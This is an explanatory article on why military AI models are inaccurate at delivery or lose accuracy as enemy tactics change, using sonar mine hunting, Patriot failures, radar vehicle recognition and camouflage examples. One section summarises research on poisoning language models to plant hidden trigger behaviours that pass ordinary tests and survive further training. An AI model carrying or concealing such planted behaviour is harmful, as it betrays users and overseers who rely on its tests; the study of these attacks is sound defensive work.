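# Faulty base algorithms in military AI, and keeping the systems current as enemy tactics change

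## What a military AI model is and why it does not stay accurate

A military AI model is software that turns raw data into a judgement an armed force can use, such as a box around a tank in drone video, a forecast that an engine will fail, or a summary of captured documents. Programmers wrote the rules of older models by hand, while most newer models learn from examples through machine learning. Both kinds have a base algorithm, the underlying method or model that later updates modify.

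A military AI system can be inaccurate when it is delivered because its base algorithm or training is flawed. It can also be accurate at first and become inaccurate later because the enemy, terrain or mission changes while the software stays the same. The operator sees missed targets or false alarms in both cases, but the remedies differ.

Mine hunting at sea is a convenient example because naval researchers in Portugal and Poland have published their data or test results in unusual detail. It is also a current problem. *How US used Navy divers, underwater drones to clear Strait of Hormuz* (Stephen N R, 2026) describes the US Navy's operation to remove Iranian mines from the strait.

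### The parts of a mine-finding model

Mine hunters search the seabed with sound. A drone or a towed body sends pulses out to both sides, and software assembles the echoes into an image, strip by strip. John Femiani, a computer scientist who works on mine detection, explains in Down To Earth's *How sea mines threaten global trade, and how navies detect them* that an object on the bottom appears as a bright highlight with a shadow stretching away from it. Surveying a wide area produces many contacts, which are anything unusual in the image. Automatic target recognition, software that finds and classifies objects of military interest in sensor data, sorts the contacts into mine-like and harmless. Mine hunters then send a diver or a camera to check.

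The algorithm is the procedure that turns an image into a list of boxes, each with a label and a confidence score. Older sonar systems used hand-designed steps that outlined the highlight and the shadow, measured them, and compared the result with a template. Newer systems use a neural network, a long series of simple calculations in which millions of adjustable numbers determine the outcome.

Training data are the examples a model learns from. For *Comparative Evaluation of Deep Object Detection Architectures for Automatic Target Recognition*, Powarzyński, Sigiel and colleagues (2026) at the Polish Naval Academy trained five existing detectors on 12,066 small image patches from five survey missions. Two people marked 18,253 objects by hand and labelled each one as a Manta (a low, squat mine), a cylinder or a harmless object. The dataset is less varied than its size suggests, because all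 the mine images show the same three dummies, two Mantas and one steel cylinder, on repeated passes and in overlapping crops. Real sonar data are hard to get. In *Side-scan sonar imaging data of underwater vehicles for mine detection*, Pessanha Santos, Moura and colleagues (2024) released a Portuguese Navy collection of 1,170 images from 2010 to 2021. In *The Battle with Data*, Whitty (2022), a US Marine officer, drew the contrast with civilian work, where developers can find thousands or even millions of labelled pictures of birds or stop signs.

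The learned parameters are the network's adjustable numbers after training has set them. No engineer writes them, and nobody can tell what a single one does by looking at it. *Mine-JEPA* (Kwon, Choi and colleagues, 2026), which used the Portuguese images, compared a small model with 5.5 million parameters against larger ones with about 21.5 million. Developers rarely start from random values. They adapt a pretrained model, which has already been trained on broad data. One pretrained model tested in *Mine-JEPA* had learned from 1.7 billion natural images, but according to *LoRA Enhanced Contrastive Learning with SAS Vision Transformers* (2026), a project with US Navy funding, such pretraining does not capture how sound travels under water.

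The surrounding software decodes the recording, sets brightness and colour, and cuts the image into patches, then merges repeated detections and adds their positions. This software can also have faults. The Polish team's images came in five rendering styles, and a mission with a different mix of styles would give the detector unfamiliar input even if the seabed were identical.

The operator comes last. They choose how confident the software must be before it raises an alarm, then review the alarms and decide where to send a diver. Powarzyński and colleagues judged their detectors better suited to ranking contacts for a human analyst than to making the final decision.

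### Training, testing and the two kinds of mistake

During training, the network processes a labelled image, and the training program measures how far the output is from the label, then adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. The program repeats this over the whole collection of images, up to 50 times in the Polish study. Whitty warns that too many similar examples can overfit the model, so that it misclassifies new data. Developers therefore test the model on labelled images kept out of training.

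A test counts two kinds of mistake. A false alarm is a rock or an old oil drum that the software marks as a mine. A missed target is a mine that it passes over. Two ratios summarise them:

Recall = mines found ÷ (mines found + mines missed)

Precision = correct alarms ÷ (correct alarms + false alarms)

Recall is the share of real targets that the model finds, and precision is the share of its alarms that are right. Pessanha Santos and colleagues got a recall of 64% and a precision of 82% from a first, basic model. On a seabed with 100 target objects, that model would find 64 and miss 36, and about 14 of its 78 alarms would be false.

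Neither number is enough on its own to judge a detector. A program that raised an alarm at every patch would have perfect recall. In one of the Polish test missions, all five detectors found every cylinder, but at best 3 in 100 of their cylinder alarms were correct. YOLOX, which raised the fewest false alarms, still averaged 0.148 for each patch without a labelled mine, or roughly 5,300 over the mission's 35,672 patches, which held 21 labelled targets. Some of those alarms are repeats because the patches overlap, but they still leave an analyst a lot of seabed to check. Operators can reduce false alarms by raising the confidence required for an alarm, but they then miss more mines. The right balance depends on the consequences of each mistake, because a missed mine can sink a ship while a false alarm wastes a dive.

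The value of a score also depends on where the test images came from. Kwon and colleagues reached about 91% recall for mines, but on a test set of 86 small crops, which is much easier than searching a whole survey. The Polish team tested its detectors on two complete missions held back from training. It used mean average precision, a figure between 0 and 1 that combines precision and recall over many thresholds and also rewards accurately placed boxes. One detector, SSD, scored 0.614 on one mission and 0.065 on the other. Faster R-CNN had the highest score on held-back patches from the training missions, 0.568, but scored only 0.064 on the mission where SSD scored 0.614. That mission had only 21 targets, so SSD's high score is unreliable. The other mission had 251 targets and no detector scored above 0.084, a result that is harder to attribute to chance.

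Nobody had tried to deceive the software. The dummies and the type of sonar stayed the same, but the seabed, the drone's course, the range and the viewing angle all varied, and the experiment could not separate their effects. This is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Zhang (2026), in *SCTD 3.0*, describes a "cliff-like performance drop" when sonar models are used in new regions, at new frequencies or from new viewing angles.

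### Faults at delivery and accuracy lost later

The parameters stored on a drone do not change with age, so a model that was once accurate loses accuracy because the world or the sensor has changed since the training data was collected. Engineers use the term "drift" for distribution shift that develops over time after a model enters service. *Benchmark II*, a report by Afina and Mannsperger for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), cites a public-health model that predicted case numbers with high accuracy at first and later overestimated them by 140%.

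An original fault is present at delivery, so the model gets cases wrong that it should have handled on its first day, whether or not anyone has noticed. Old recordings can help distinguish such a fault from drift. If the model also fails on recordings from the time of delivery that nobody used in training or testing, the fault was there from the start. If it does well on those but badly on this month's, conditions have changed since delivery.

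An original flaw and a change in enemy tactics often combine. Suppose, with invented figures, that a navy buys a model trained only on Mantas and cylinders. It finds 90% of those and 20% of a third, wedge-shaped design. While wedges make up 5% of the mines in the water, overall recall is 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 20%, or 86.5%, and the navy sees no problem. If the enemy then lays more wedges and their share rises to 60%, recall falls to 0.40 × 90% + 0.60 × 20%, or 48%, even though the model has not changed. The model was weak against wedges from the start, but this had little effect on recall while they were rare. Powarzyński and colleagues acknowledge that the Polish tests could not have caught such a gap, because the tests used the same dummy designs as the training.

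A change of mission can have the same effect, even if the enemy changes nothing. *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options* (Stone, 2026) gives an example from the contractor on the Navy's mine-hunting project, in which drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic must now find Iranian mines in the Strait of Hormuz.

### The life cycle

There is no agreed list of the stages in an AI system's life. Afina and Mannsperger regard this as a practical problem because it leaves unclear who is responsible for the system's behaviour at a given stage and which tests apply. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, 2025), also written for UNIDIR, lists stages from design and development through testing and deployment to updates and decommissioning. For the mine finder, it is useful to divide the stages slightly more finely into design, data collection,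 training, testing, fielding, monitoring, update and retirement.

During design, the navy decides what the model must find, which sonar it will use, and how many misses and false alarms are acceptable. Data collection comes next and is slow. According to Zhang, whose own collection began in 2023, a day at sea with high-resolution sonar often yields only a few dozen usable image snippets. Training is quicker. The Polish team trained each detector in 7 to 33 hours on one desktop graphics card. For testing, Afina and Mannsperger distinguish three kinds of test, and passing one does not substitute for passing the others. Reliability tests check whether the system performs as claimed, robustness tests check whether it copes with inputs unlike its training data, and security tests check whether it withstands deliberate attack.

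Fielding puts a fixed version of the model on the drones, whose computers are often weaker than the laboratory's. The fielded model is the exact version a unit is using. Monitoring compares its output with whatever divers and cameras confirm. An update usually means retraining, which changes the model's learned parameters using new or additional data and requires repeating collection, training and testing. Afina and Mannsperger found that retirement gets the least attention of any stage. However, a retired model's data and records can stay sensitive long afterwards, and the units that relied on it need to know that it is gone.

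### What war changes

Civilian models also become less accurate over time, but mostly because seasons, habits and equipment change for reasons unrelated to the software, whereas an enemy changes in order to defeat the model. Whitty describes simple, consistent camouflage that makes equipment look different in operations than it did in an opponent's training data. He concludes that a military model needs a steady supply of current examples and repeated revalidation. Banks and e-mail providers also face opponents who adapt, but their customers soon tell them about fraud and spam.

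Feedback of that kind is scarce in war. Divers who inspect an alarm learn whether it was right, so a navy can estimate the software's precision in the field. But nobody dives where the software raised no alarm, so a missed mine is discovered when a second search finds it or a ship sets it off, and some are never discovered. Recall in the field therefore stays largely unknown, although it matters more than precision to a ship's crew.

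Secrecy prevents developers from pooling the few good examples. US and NATO test ranges recorded real mine types, including the Manta, in the 2000s and 2010s, but Zhang notes that most of those datasets remain closed. Broken communications also cause delays. The Polish team's drones stored their sonar records on board, and the researchers could retrieve the records only after recovering the drones. For land forces, Whitty points to limited storage and bandwidth near the front, where units would have to send back new data and receive corrected models.

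Mine-finding systems are a small part of military AI in 2026. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) divides the field into decision support (including software that nominates targets), autonomous weapons, logistics and mission support, and office administration. More than 100,000 people use the Pentagon's Maven Smart System (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026), whose image recognition marks possible targets in satellite and drone pictures (Tom's Hardware, *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, 2026). Language models are even more widely used. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's central portal for them, had recorded almost 1.7 million users by July (Kelley, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, 2026), and its models include ones from OpenAI, xAI and Google (ExecutiveGov, *Cameron Stanley*, 2026).

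## How faults get into the base algorithm and stay there

A fault present at delivery can come from a programmer's arithmetic error or a wrong assumption about how the system will be used in combat. In a learned model, it can also come from narrow or mislabelled training data, or from an adapted pretrained model. The best-documented cases are old ones that governments investigated after people had died. Two of them involve Patriot, the US Army's surface-to-air missile system. Patriot used rules written by programmers, not machine learning, so investigators could trace its faults in far more detail than anyone can trace a fault in a neural network.

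### An arithmetic error at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot battery protecting the Dhahran air base did not fire at it. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, traced the failure to the way the battery's computer kept time.

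Patriot's software tracks a missile by using its last observed position and speed to predict where it will be at the next radar pulse. The software then processes echoes only from the range gate, a window around the predicted position. An echo inside the window confirms the track. If the window is in the wrong place, the software discards the missile's echo and the battery has no target to engage. The prediction depends on elapsed time, so an error in the time shifts the window.

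The clock counted tenths of a second from the moment the crew switched the system on, and stored the count as a whole number. To get seconds, the software multiplied the count by 0.1. Binary notation has no exact form for 0.1, just as decimal notation has none for one third. The digits run 0.0001100110011… without end, and the computer, a 1970s design, had only 24 bits in which to hold them. The computer scientist Robert Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, calculated that the stored value was 0.1 × (1 − 2⁻²⁰). Each tick was therefore short by 0.1 × 2⁻²⁰ seconds, or about a ten-millionth of a second. The battery had been running for over 100 hours:

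Ticks in 100 hours = 100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3,600,000

Clock error = 3,600,000 × 0.1 × 2⁻²⁰ ≈ 0.3433 seconds

GAO's table lists this as a window 687 metres out of place, which corresponds to a Scud flying at about 2,000 metres per second. Elsewhere GAO gives the Scud's speed as roughly 3,750 miles per hour, or 1,676 metres per second, which would make the shift about 575 metres. With either shift, the window missed the Scud. Recordings from Israeli batteries showed a shift of 20% after eight hours, and officials at the Patriot Project Office, which maintained the software, told GAO that the system could not track a Scud once the shift reached 50%. The shift grows in proportion to running time, so tracking failed after about 20 hours, and by 100 hours the shift was five times that limit.

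Skeel noticed a gap in this explanation. The software finds the time between two radar pulses by subtracting one clock reading from another. If both readings are too low by the same one part in a million, the subtraction removes almost all of the error. Skeel reports that programmers added a more accurate conversion routine for the Gulf War, to cope with fast ballistic missiles. About half a dozen places in the program needed the routine, but the programmers did not insert it in all of them, so the software subtracted an uncorrected reading from a corrected one. For two pulses one second apart after 100 hours, the old method gives 0.999999 seconds, and mixing the two methods gives 1.343 seconds. Skeel does not name his source, and GAO does not mention the routine. If he is right, the rounding error had done little harm for years and became dangerous only after the incomplete fix.

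The Army received the Israeli recordings on 11 February, two weeks before the soldiers died at Dhahran, and released corrected software on 16 February. But officials thought the Israeli experience was unusual, because they assumed that other crews did not run their systems for eight hours at a stretch. They never used the recordings to calculate when tracking would fail. On 21 February the project office warned users about "very long run times" without giving a number of hours. Restarting the system takes 60 to 90 seconds and would have reset the clock to zero. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the deaths, and officials blamed the delay on wartime transport. A correct window would have let the battery fire, but the missile might still have missed. Skeel mentions serious doubts about whether Patriot could hit Scuds at all.

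### Wrong assumptions in the design

The rounding error grew large because the Army used Patriot in a way its designers had not expected. They built it for Europe, to shoot down Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about Mach 2, or 1,500 miles per hour. They expected crews to move often to avoid detection, running the system for only a few hours at each site. In the Gulf, the Army put batteries in fixed positions, left at least one running for more than four days, and used them against missiles flying at Mach 5. The same clock error would shift the window by only about 7 metres after three hours against a Mach 2 target. The longer running time and faster targets made the shift about a hundred times larger.

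Missing data helped hide the fault. Patriot had no built-in recorder, and US commanders decided against portable ones because they feared the recorders would shut the system down. The Army therefore learned of the problem from Israeli crews, who had recorded their data. By September 1991 the Army had run an endurance test to look for other faults that long periods of operation might cause.

A different assumption contributed to the loss of a British Tornado in the Iraq War. On 22 March 2003 a US Patriot battery shot down the aircraft as it returned to its base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The classification rules used an object's flight profile and other features,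 including whether it answered an electronic "friend or foe" query. Because the rules had to cover anti-radiation missiles worldwide, they were "very broad", and the Tornado met them when it began its descent. The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry concluded that the rules should have been much tighter and reflected the known threat from Iraq.

The software correctly applied faulty rules. Broad rules raise recall but lower precision. They flag unfamiliar missiles, which matters to a crew that may be the target, but they also flag friendly aircraft. If Iraq had obtained a missile unknown to Western intelligence, tighter rules might have missed it.

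The board listed several other contributing factors. The Tornado's transponder, which should have answered the query, had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted query that all coalition aircraft could answer. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider air picture. They had about a minute to decide, and they had been trained to fire early and trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

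In the American investigation, by contrast, US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found that the crew had followed existing procedures (*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). The two investigations' findings are compatible, because a working transponder would have prevented the shooting even under the broad rules, and tighter rules might have done so without one.

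### Narrow and mislabelled training data

GAO's investigators could check the Patriot fault in individual machine instructions. A learned model has no such instruction to correct, because its behaviour comes from examples. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) contrasts older autonomous weapons, which follow fairly predictable rules, with models whose accuracy can fall quickly outside their training conditions, even when a person would consider the change irrelevant. Developers can also narrow a model after training by tuning it repeatedly for one place. In the paper's example, a weapon trained on many landscapes but validated only in temperate Europe may do badly in the tropics.

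A US Air Force trial from 2021 is an early military example. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reported an account of it by Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence officer. An experimental target-recognition program first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle, then from another sensor looking for several missiles from almost straight above. Simpson said the program was right perhaps 25% of the time but 90% confident, and he blamed the training data.

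His figures are spoken estimates, and the trial changed the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles together, so it cannot show which change mattered most. The overconfidence is a separate problem, because an alarm threshold of 80%, for example, does little against errors made with 90% confidence.

Newer evidence comes from synthetic aperture radar, which produces images of the ground by day or night and in any weather. For more than 25 years, researchers have measured progress on MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten military vehicles. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained a modern network that identified 99.1% of the standard test images. Shaya then blanked out the middle of every image, including the vehicle, and retrained and retested the network on the thin frame of ground that remained. It still scored 73.3%, compared with 10% for guessing.

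Something in the ground around each vehicle was enough to tell the vehicles apart, but nobody can say exactly what, because the details of how the images were collected are not public. Researchers had warned about the problem since 2004. The standard MSTAR test does not expose it because the test and training images were taken under such similar conditions, with the radar looking down at 15 degrees for the test images and 17 degrees for the training images. *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025) describes MSTAR's harder tests, at 30 and 45 degrees.

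Shaya tested what happens when the ground does change, using ATRNet-STAR, a newer and larger collection. It shows 40 types of civilian vehicle, so the results are only a guide to performance on military targets. A network trained on two simple scenes scored 96.8% on other images of those scenes and 22.8% on three new, more cluttered ones. When Shaya showed the network only the vehicle, its accuracy in the new scenes rose to 30.8%. The background therefore accounted for only a small part of the lost accuracy.

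Shaya also ran tests that varied only the viewing angle. Networks trained on a single angle scored between 83% and 89% at that angle. Across all the combinations tested, accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Adding more training angles did not help, because the total number of images stayed the same, leaving fewer for each angle. Shaya used only 230 images per vehicle, and a larger collection might give a better result. The survey *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) reports more generally that accuracy often falls when the angle, the sensor or the configuration of the target changes.

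Adding some of the missing training data can lower accuracy on the vehicles that still lack it. Shaya trained a network to identify 40 vehicles from images taken at 15 degrees, and its accuracy on images taken at 60 degrees was 22.4%. Shaya then added 60-degree images of 30 of the vehicles to the training data. Accuracy at 60 degrees was 68.6% on those 30 but fell to 9.0% on the other ten, and the network identified 89.5% of the images of those ten as one of the 30. A unit that tested the system only on the 30 would have little reason to suspect the gap. Because the software always has the viewing angle, Shaya proposes that it pass an image to an analyst when the training data have no images near that angle for one of the possible vehicles.

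Wrong labels cause a different kind of fault, because the model learns the mistake as the correct answer. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 images in a training set show a rocket launcher, and the labellers always mark it as a fuel truck. A model that reproduces the labels perfectly will call every launcher a truck. If the same people label the test images, the model will score 100%, although its true accuracy is 90% and its recall for the launcher is zero. Scattered mistakes usually do less damage because they do not teach the model one consistent wrong answer. To find a consistent mistake, developers need evidence from outside the images, such as a record of which vehicle was parked where.

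### Faults inherited from a pretrained model

Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that many military systems already rely on models and tools from civilian research. A developer who adapts such a model inherits any faults from its earlier training, usually without seeing the data that caused them.

Pretraining on more relevant data does not necessarily help. Shaya repeated the radar experiments with SARATR-X, which had learned from about 180,000 radar images, whereas the first network had learned from photographs. Both scored 99.1% on the standard MSTAR test. On images with the vehicle removed, SARATR-X scored 79.2%, about six points more than the first network, so it made more use of the background. A buyer who compared only the standard scores would have seen no difference. Shaya suggests, but did not test, that radar pretraining made the model especially good at recognising ground texture.

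Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, showed that such habits can survive further training. Models trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, associate a round yellow shape with tennis balls. Salman and colleagues adapted one of these models to CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures with no tennis ball category. Pasting a yellow disc onto the test pictures changed the adapted model's answers, but a model trained only on CIFAR-10 was not sensitive to the disc.

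They explain why with a simple linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. For each training example, the training program adjusts a weight as follows:

Change in weight = − learning rate × error × value of that input

Suppose one input records whether a picture contains a yellow disc, and the pretrained weight on that input is far too high. If no picture in the new data contains a yellow disc, the input is always zero. Each update to the weight is then zero too, so the fault remains however long training lasts. A test set without yellow discs will not reveal it either. Similarly, a detector that developers adapt with desert images may keep the pretrained model's errors about snow.

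In a neural network, many features share the same parameters, so training on one can disturb another. Salman and colleagues found that inherited faults were weaker when they retrained the whole network than when they retrained only its last layer. In one experiment, they planted an artificial marker in the original pictures and spread it evenly across the categories in the new ones. Retraining the whole network on the new pictures removed the fault, but retraining only the last layer left some of it.

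Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, are more optimistic. They deliberately pretrained a model to tell men from women, then adapted it to recognise 11 features in photographs of faces, using 1,024 images for each. The adapted model made noticeably more gender-biased errors on only four of the 11. The gap closed with enough data, at about 512 images for earrings and about 4,096 for bags under the eyes. In one case, a modest change to the mix of images also cut the bias almost in half without reducing performance. They retrained every layer, which they think explains much of why their results differ from those of Salman and colleagues.

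This remedy works best when developers know what the fault is, because they can then choose images that contradict it. It also needs enough images, and 4,096 is more than three times the number of sonar images in the Portuguese Navy's collection, although the tasks are too different for a direct comparison.

### Hidden behaviours that somebody planted

The yellow-disc fault was an accident, but an attacker can create such a fault deliberately through data poisoning, which means planting misleading examples in a model's training data. Developers of language models take much of their training text from the public web, where anyone can publish. An enemy may also be able to poison data that a force gathers in the field. Attackers usually want the behaviour they plant to appear only in response to a particular trigger, so that the model passes ordinary tests.

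*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) showed that, for at least one simple behaviour, the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stays nearly constant as the training data grows. Researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which for a large model would mean an impractical number of documents. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data. The hidden behaviour, producing gibberish in response to a certain phrase, was harmless.

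The attack worked on models of every size with 250 documents, but not with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of their training data. Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or for more harmful behaviours.

Souly and colleagues did not test whether the behaviour would survive the later training that turns a raw language model into a usable product. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that a more harmful behaviour planted in pretraining can survive later training on clean data in models of up to 4 billion parameters.

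A buyer who suspects a hidden behaviour can try to train it away if the supplier gives enough access to the model. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested a way of doing this without knowing the trigger. In 115 experiments on an 8-billion-parameter model, a first round of further training erased about 56% of the hidden behaviours. The other 44% stayed intact, became weaker, or changed so that the old trigger set off a different action. A second step removed almost all of the rest. When the model had several hidden behaviours at once, the first round erased only about 36% of them.

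Huang and colleagues knew which behaviours they had planted, so they could check whether those behaviours were gone. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't do this, and a clean test result after further training may mean only that nobody tried the right input. Huang and colleagues also planted the behaviours late, by adapting a finished model, so their success rates may not apply to faults from pretraining.

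### One model in many systems

A force may use the same pretrained model in its drones, satellite analysis and ship sensors. If the model has a blind spot that survives adaptation, all three can have it. The risk is more concentrated with language models, because the GenAI.mil portal gives a very large number of Pentagon staff the same few models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) cites earlier work by Kleinberg and Raghavan on this problem. When several institutions use the same model, their errors from it become perfectly correlated, so having several decision-makers no longer provides a check.

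In a hypothetical case, three systems watch the same road, and each misses a certain disguised launcher one time in ten. If their errors are independent, all three miss it one time in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If they share a model and fail on the same images, all three miss it one time in ten, which is 100 times as often. With a shared model, an enemy who finds a disguise that works against one system can expect it to work against the others.

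Models bought from three different suppliers may still share the same errors. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) points out that developers of large models use overlapping data and similar designs and training recipes. Many also use distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one, and exploitable defects in the larger model can pass to every smaller model trained this way.

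Sharing also lets one repair reach every user. With the Patriot batteries in the Gulf, for example, Israeli crews supplied the recordings, a single office in Alabama wrote the correction, and the same software went out to every Patriot site. If the United States and Israel had been using unrelated systems, the Army would have learned nothing about its own from the Israeli recordings. More people also look for faults in a widely used model, and an armed force can test one model more thoroughly than ten.

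But a repair helps only the units that have received it, and at Dhahran it came a day late. Learned models are harder to repair because when a supplier corrects a pretrained model, the copies that others have already adapted keep their old parameters. Each developer has to repeat the adaptation on the corrected version and test the result, so one repair at the source can mean dozens of smaller projects.

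A shared system can keep some of the protection that comes from variety. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), writing mainly about fairness in civilian decisions, argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that an institution can combine several algorithms into one and have everybody use the combination. The combination can perform at least as well as the separate algorithms, and often better. The algorithms still need to have different faults, and running several of them on every image takes computing power that a small drone may not have.

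## How an enemy's change of tactics makes a model wrong

A model that was sound at delivery can fail because the enemy changes how the targets look, how many there are, or what a familiar object or activity indicates. The enemy needs no access to the software to do this. Statisticians treat the three changes as separate kinds of distribution shift. The distinction matters in practice because new training images correct the errors caused by some of these shifts but not others.

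### Three kinds of distribution shift

In the usual notation, x stands for what the sensor records and y for what the object really is, such as a launcher or a lorry. P(x) is how often each appearance turns up, and P(y) is how often each kind of object turns up. P(y|x) is the probability that an object with appearance x is of kind y. The training data and the battlefield each have their own version of the combined distribution:

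P(x, y) = P(y|x) × P(x)

Covariate shift means that the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes while the probability of each label given an input, P(y|x), stays the same. For example, crews may repaint their green tanks white for winter. The correct label for a picture of one is still "tank", but a detector trained on summer pictures had no white tanks in its training data.

Label shift means that P(y), the share of each kind of object, changes while each kind looks the same as before. If the enemy withdraws most of its rocket launchers from a sector, the detector raises about as many false alarms as before but correctly detects far fewer launchers.

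Concept shift means that P(y|x) changes. Suppose the enemy starts carrying drone crews in ordinary delivery vans. The vans look the same as before, but the label "harmless", which was right last month, is now sometimes wrong.

*Transcending Transcend* (2020), a study of malware detectors, uses the same three categories but says it can be extremely difficult to tell how much error each one causes. Security researchers therefore often call all three "concept drift". Military tactics are just as hard to sort into these categories, because one tactic can cause several kinds of shift.

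Camouflage is covariate shift as long as the disguised target still looks different from everything around it. The model may never have seen a tank under a new pattern of netting, but developers can teach it to recognize one with labelled examples. If the netting makes the tank look exactly like a bush, P(y|x) changes too, because what looks like a bush in a picture is now sometimes a tank. More pictures from the same camera will not separate the two, so the force needs another sensor, such as radar, or a view from a different angle.

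Decoys also change P(y|x). A picture of a launcher used to mean a launcher, and now it sometimes means a plywood copy.

New equipment first causes covariate shift because it looks different from the equipment in the training data, and the model may have no label for it. As the enemy builds more of it, P(y) also changes, as with the wedge-shaped mines in the earlier invented example.

New movement patterns affect models that use an object's track as well as its picture. A model may have learned that lorries driving in a close column at night are a supply convoy. If the enemy starts sending the lorries out one at a time by day, among civilian traffic, such columns become rare and a lone lorry is more likely to be carrying enemy supplies than it was in the training data.

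### A worked example with camouflage and decoys

Suppose a drone unit's detector examines 1,000 objects, of which 100 are targets. It flags 90% of the targets and 5% of the other objects.

Targets found = 100 × 90% = 90

False alarms = 900 × 5% = 45

Precision = 90 ÷ (90 + 45) = 67%

The enemy then camouflages its vehicles, which cuts recall from 90% to 45%. It also replaces 100 of the harmless objects with decoys, 80% of which raise an alarm. The remaining 800 harmless objects raise alarms at the same rate as before.

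Targets found = 100 × 45% = 45

False alarms from decoys = 100 × 80% = 80

False alarms from other objects = 800 × 5% = 40

Precision = 45 ÷ (45 + 80 + 40) = 27%

The table shows the two tactics separately and adds a case in which the enemy withdraws 80 of its 100 targets and harmless objects take their place.

| Situation | Targets found | Targets missed | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
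| Before the change | 90 | 10 | 45 | 90% | 67% |
| Camouflage only | 45 | 55 | 45 | 45% | 50% |
| Decoys only | 90 | 10 | 120 | 90% | 43% |
| Camouflage and decoys | 45 | 55 | 120 | 45% | 27% |
| Most targets withdrawn | 18 | 2 | 49 | 90% | 27% |

With camouflage and decoys together, operators see 165 alarms instead of 135, even though the detector finds half as many targets. If the unit fires one weapon at every alarm, it uses 1.5 weapons per target found before the change and 3.7 afterwards. Raising the confidence threshold may not help much, because a good decoy can score as high as a real vehicle, and the higher threshold is likely to exclude camouflaged vehicles first.

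Precision also falls to 27% if the enemy withdraws targets without using any deception. The detector still finds nine targets in ten, so retraining it on new pictures of the targets would achieve little. To tell this case from the one with camouflage and decoys, the unit would need to know the detector's recall, which is harder to measure in the field than precision.

### How Marines evaded a detector

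In his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*, the defence analyst Paul Scharre recounts an early military demonstration. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, was developing a system to warn an infantry squad of people approaching it in a city. According to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, a squad of Marines spent six days walking around in front of the system to provide training data. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to touch the system's robot undetected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one stripped a fir tree and held it in front of him.

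The system had learned what a walking person looks like. Somersaulting was an example of covariate shift, because it changed how people looked but an observer would still have called them people. The box was closer to concept shift, because a cardboard box had presumably been harmless before, and this one hid two Marines.

Eight attempts are a small sample, but a detector that caught each Marine half the time would miss eight independent attempts only once in 256. The attempts were not fully independent, since some Marines worked in pairs. The account comes from one DARPA official, Phil Root, and concerns an experimental system with six days of data. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result did not indicate what AI could do in 2023, and detectors have improved since then. The test is still good evidence of how quickly people can adapt, because the Marines found several methods that worked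 within a day and needed no knowledge of the algorithm.

### RAND's work on cybersecurity data

To measure how fast a model loses accuracy, researchers need dated records that cover a long period. Such records are easier to find in cybersecurity than in land warfare. In *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters* (2024), Steier, Van Hegewald and colleagues at the research organisation RAND examined network intrusion detection and malware identification for the US Air Force. They found distribution shift in the standard datasets for both tasks.

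They recommend a dataset segmentation test for any AI-based cybersecurity system. In its simplest form, the evaluator divides the records by date, trains the model on an early period and tests it on later ones. Shuffling all the records together first would hide the problem, because the model would then train on examples from the same months as its test. The loss of accuracy over time gives what RAND calls a data decay rate, from which an evaluator can estimate the system's shelf life, the time before it needs complete retraining. With invented figures, a model that starts at 96% accuracy and loses two percentage points a month will reach a minimum acceptable accuracy of 86% in five months:

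Shelf life = (96 − 86) ÷ 2 = 5 months

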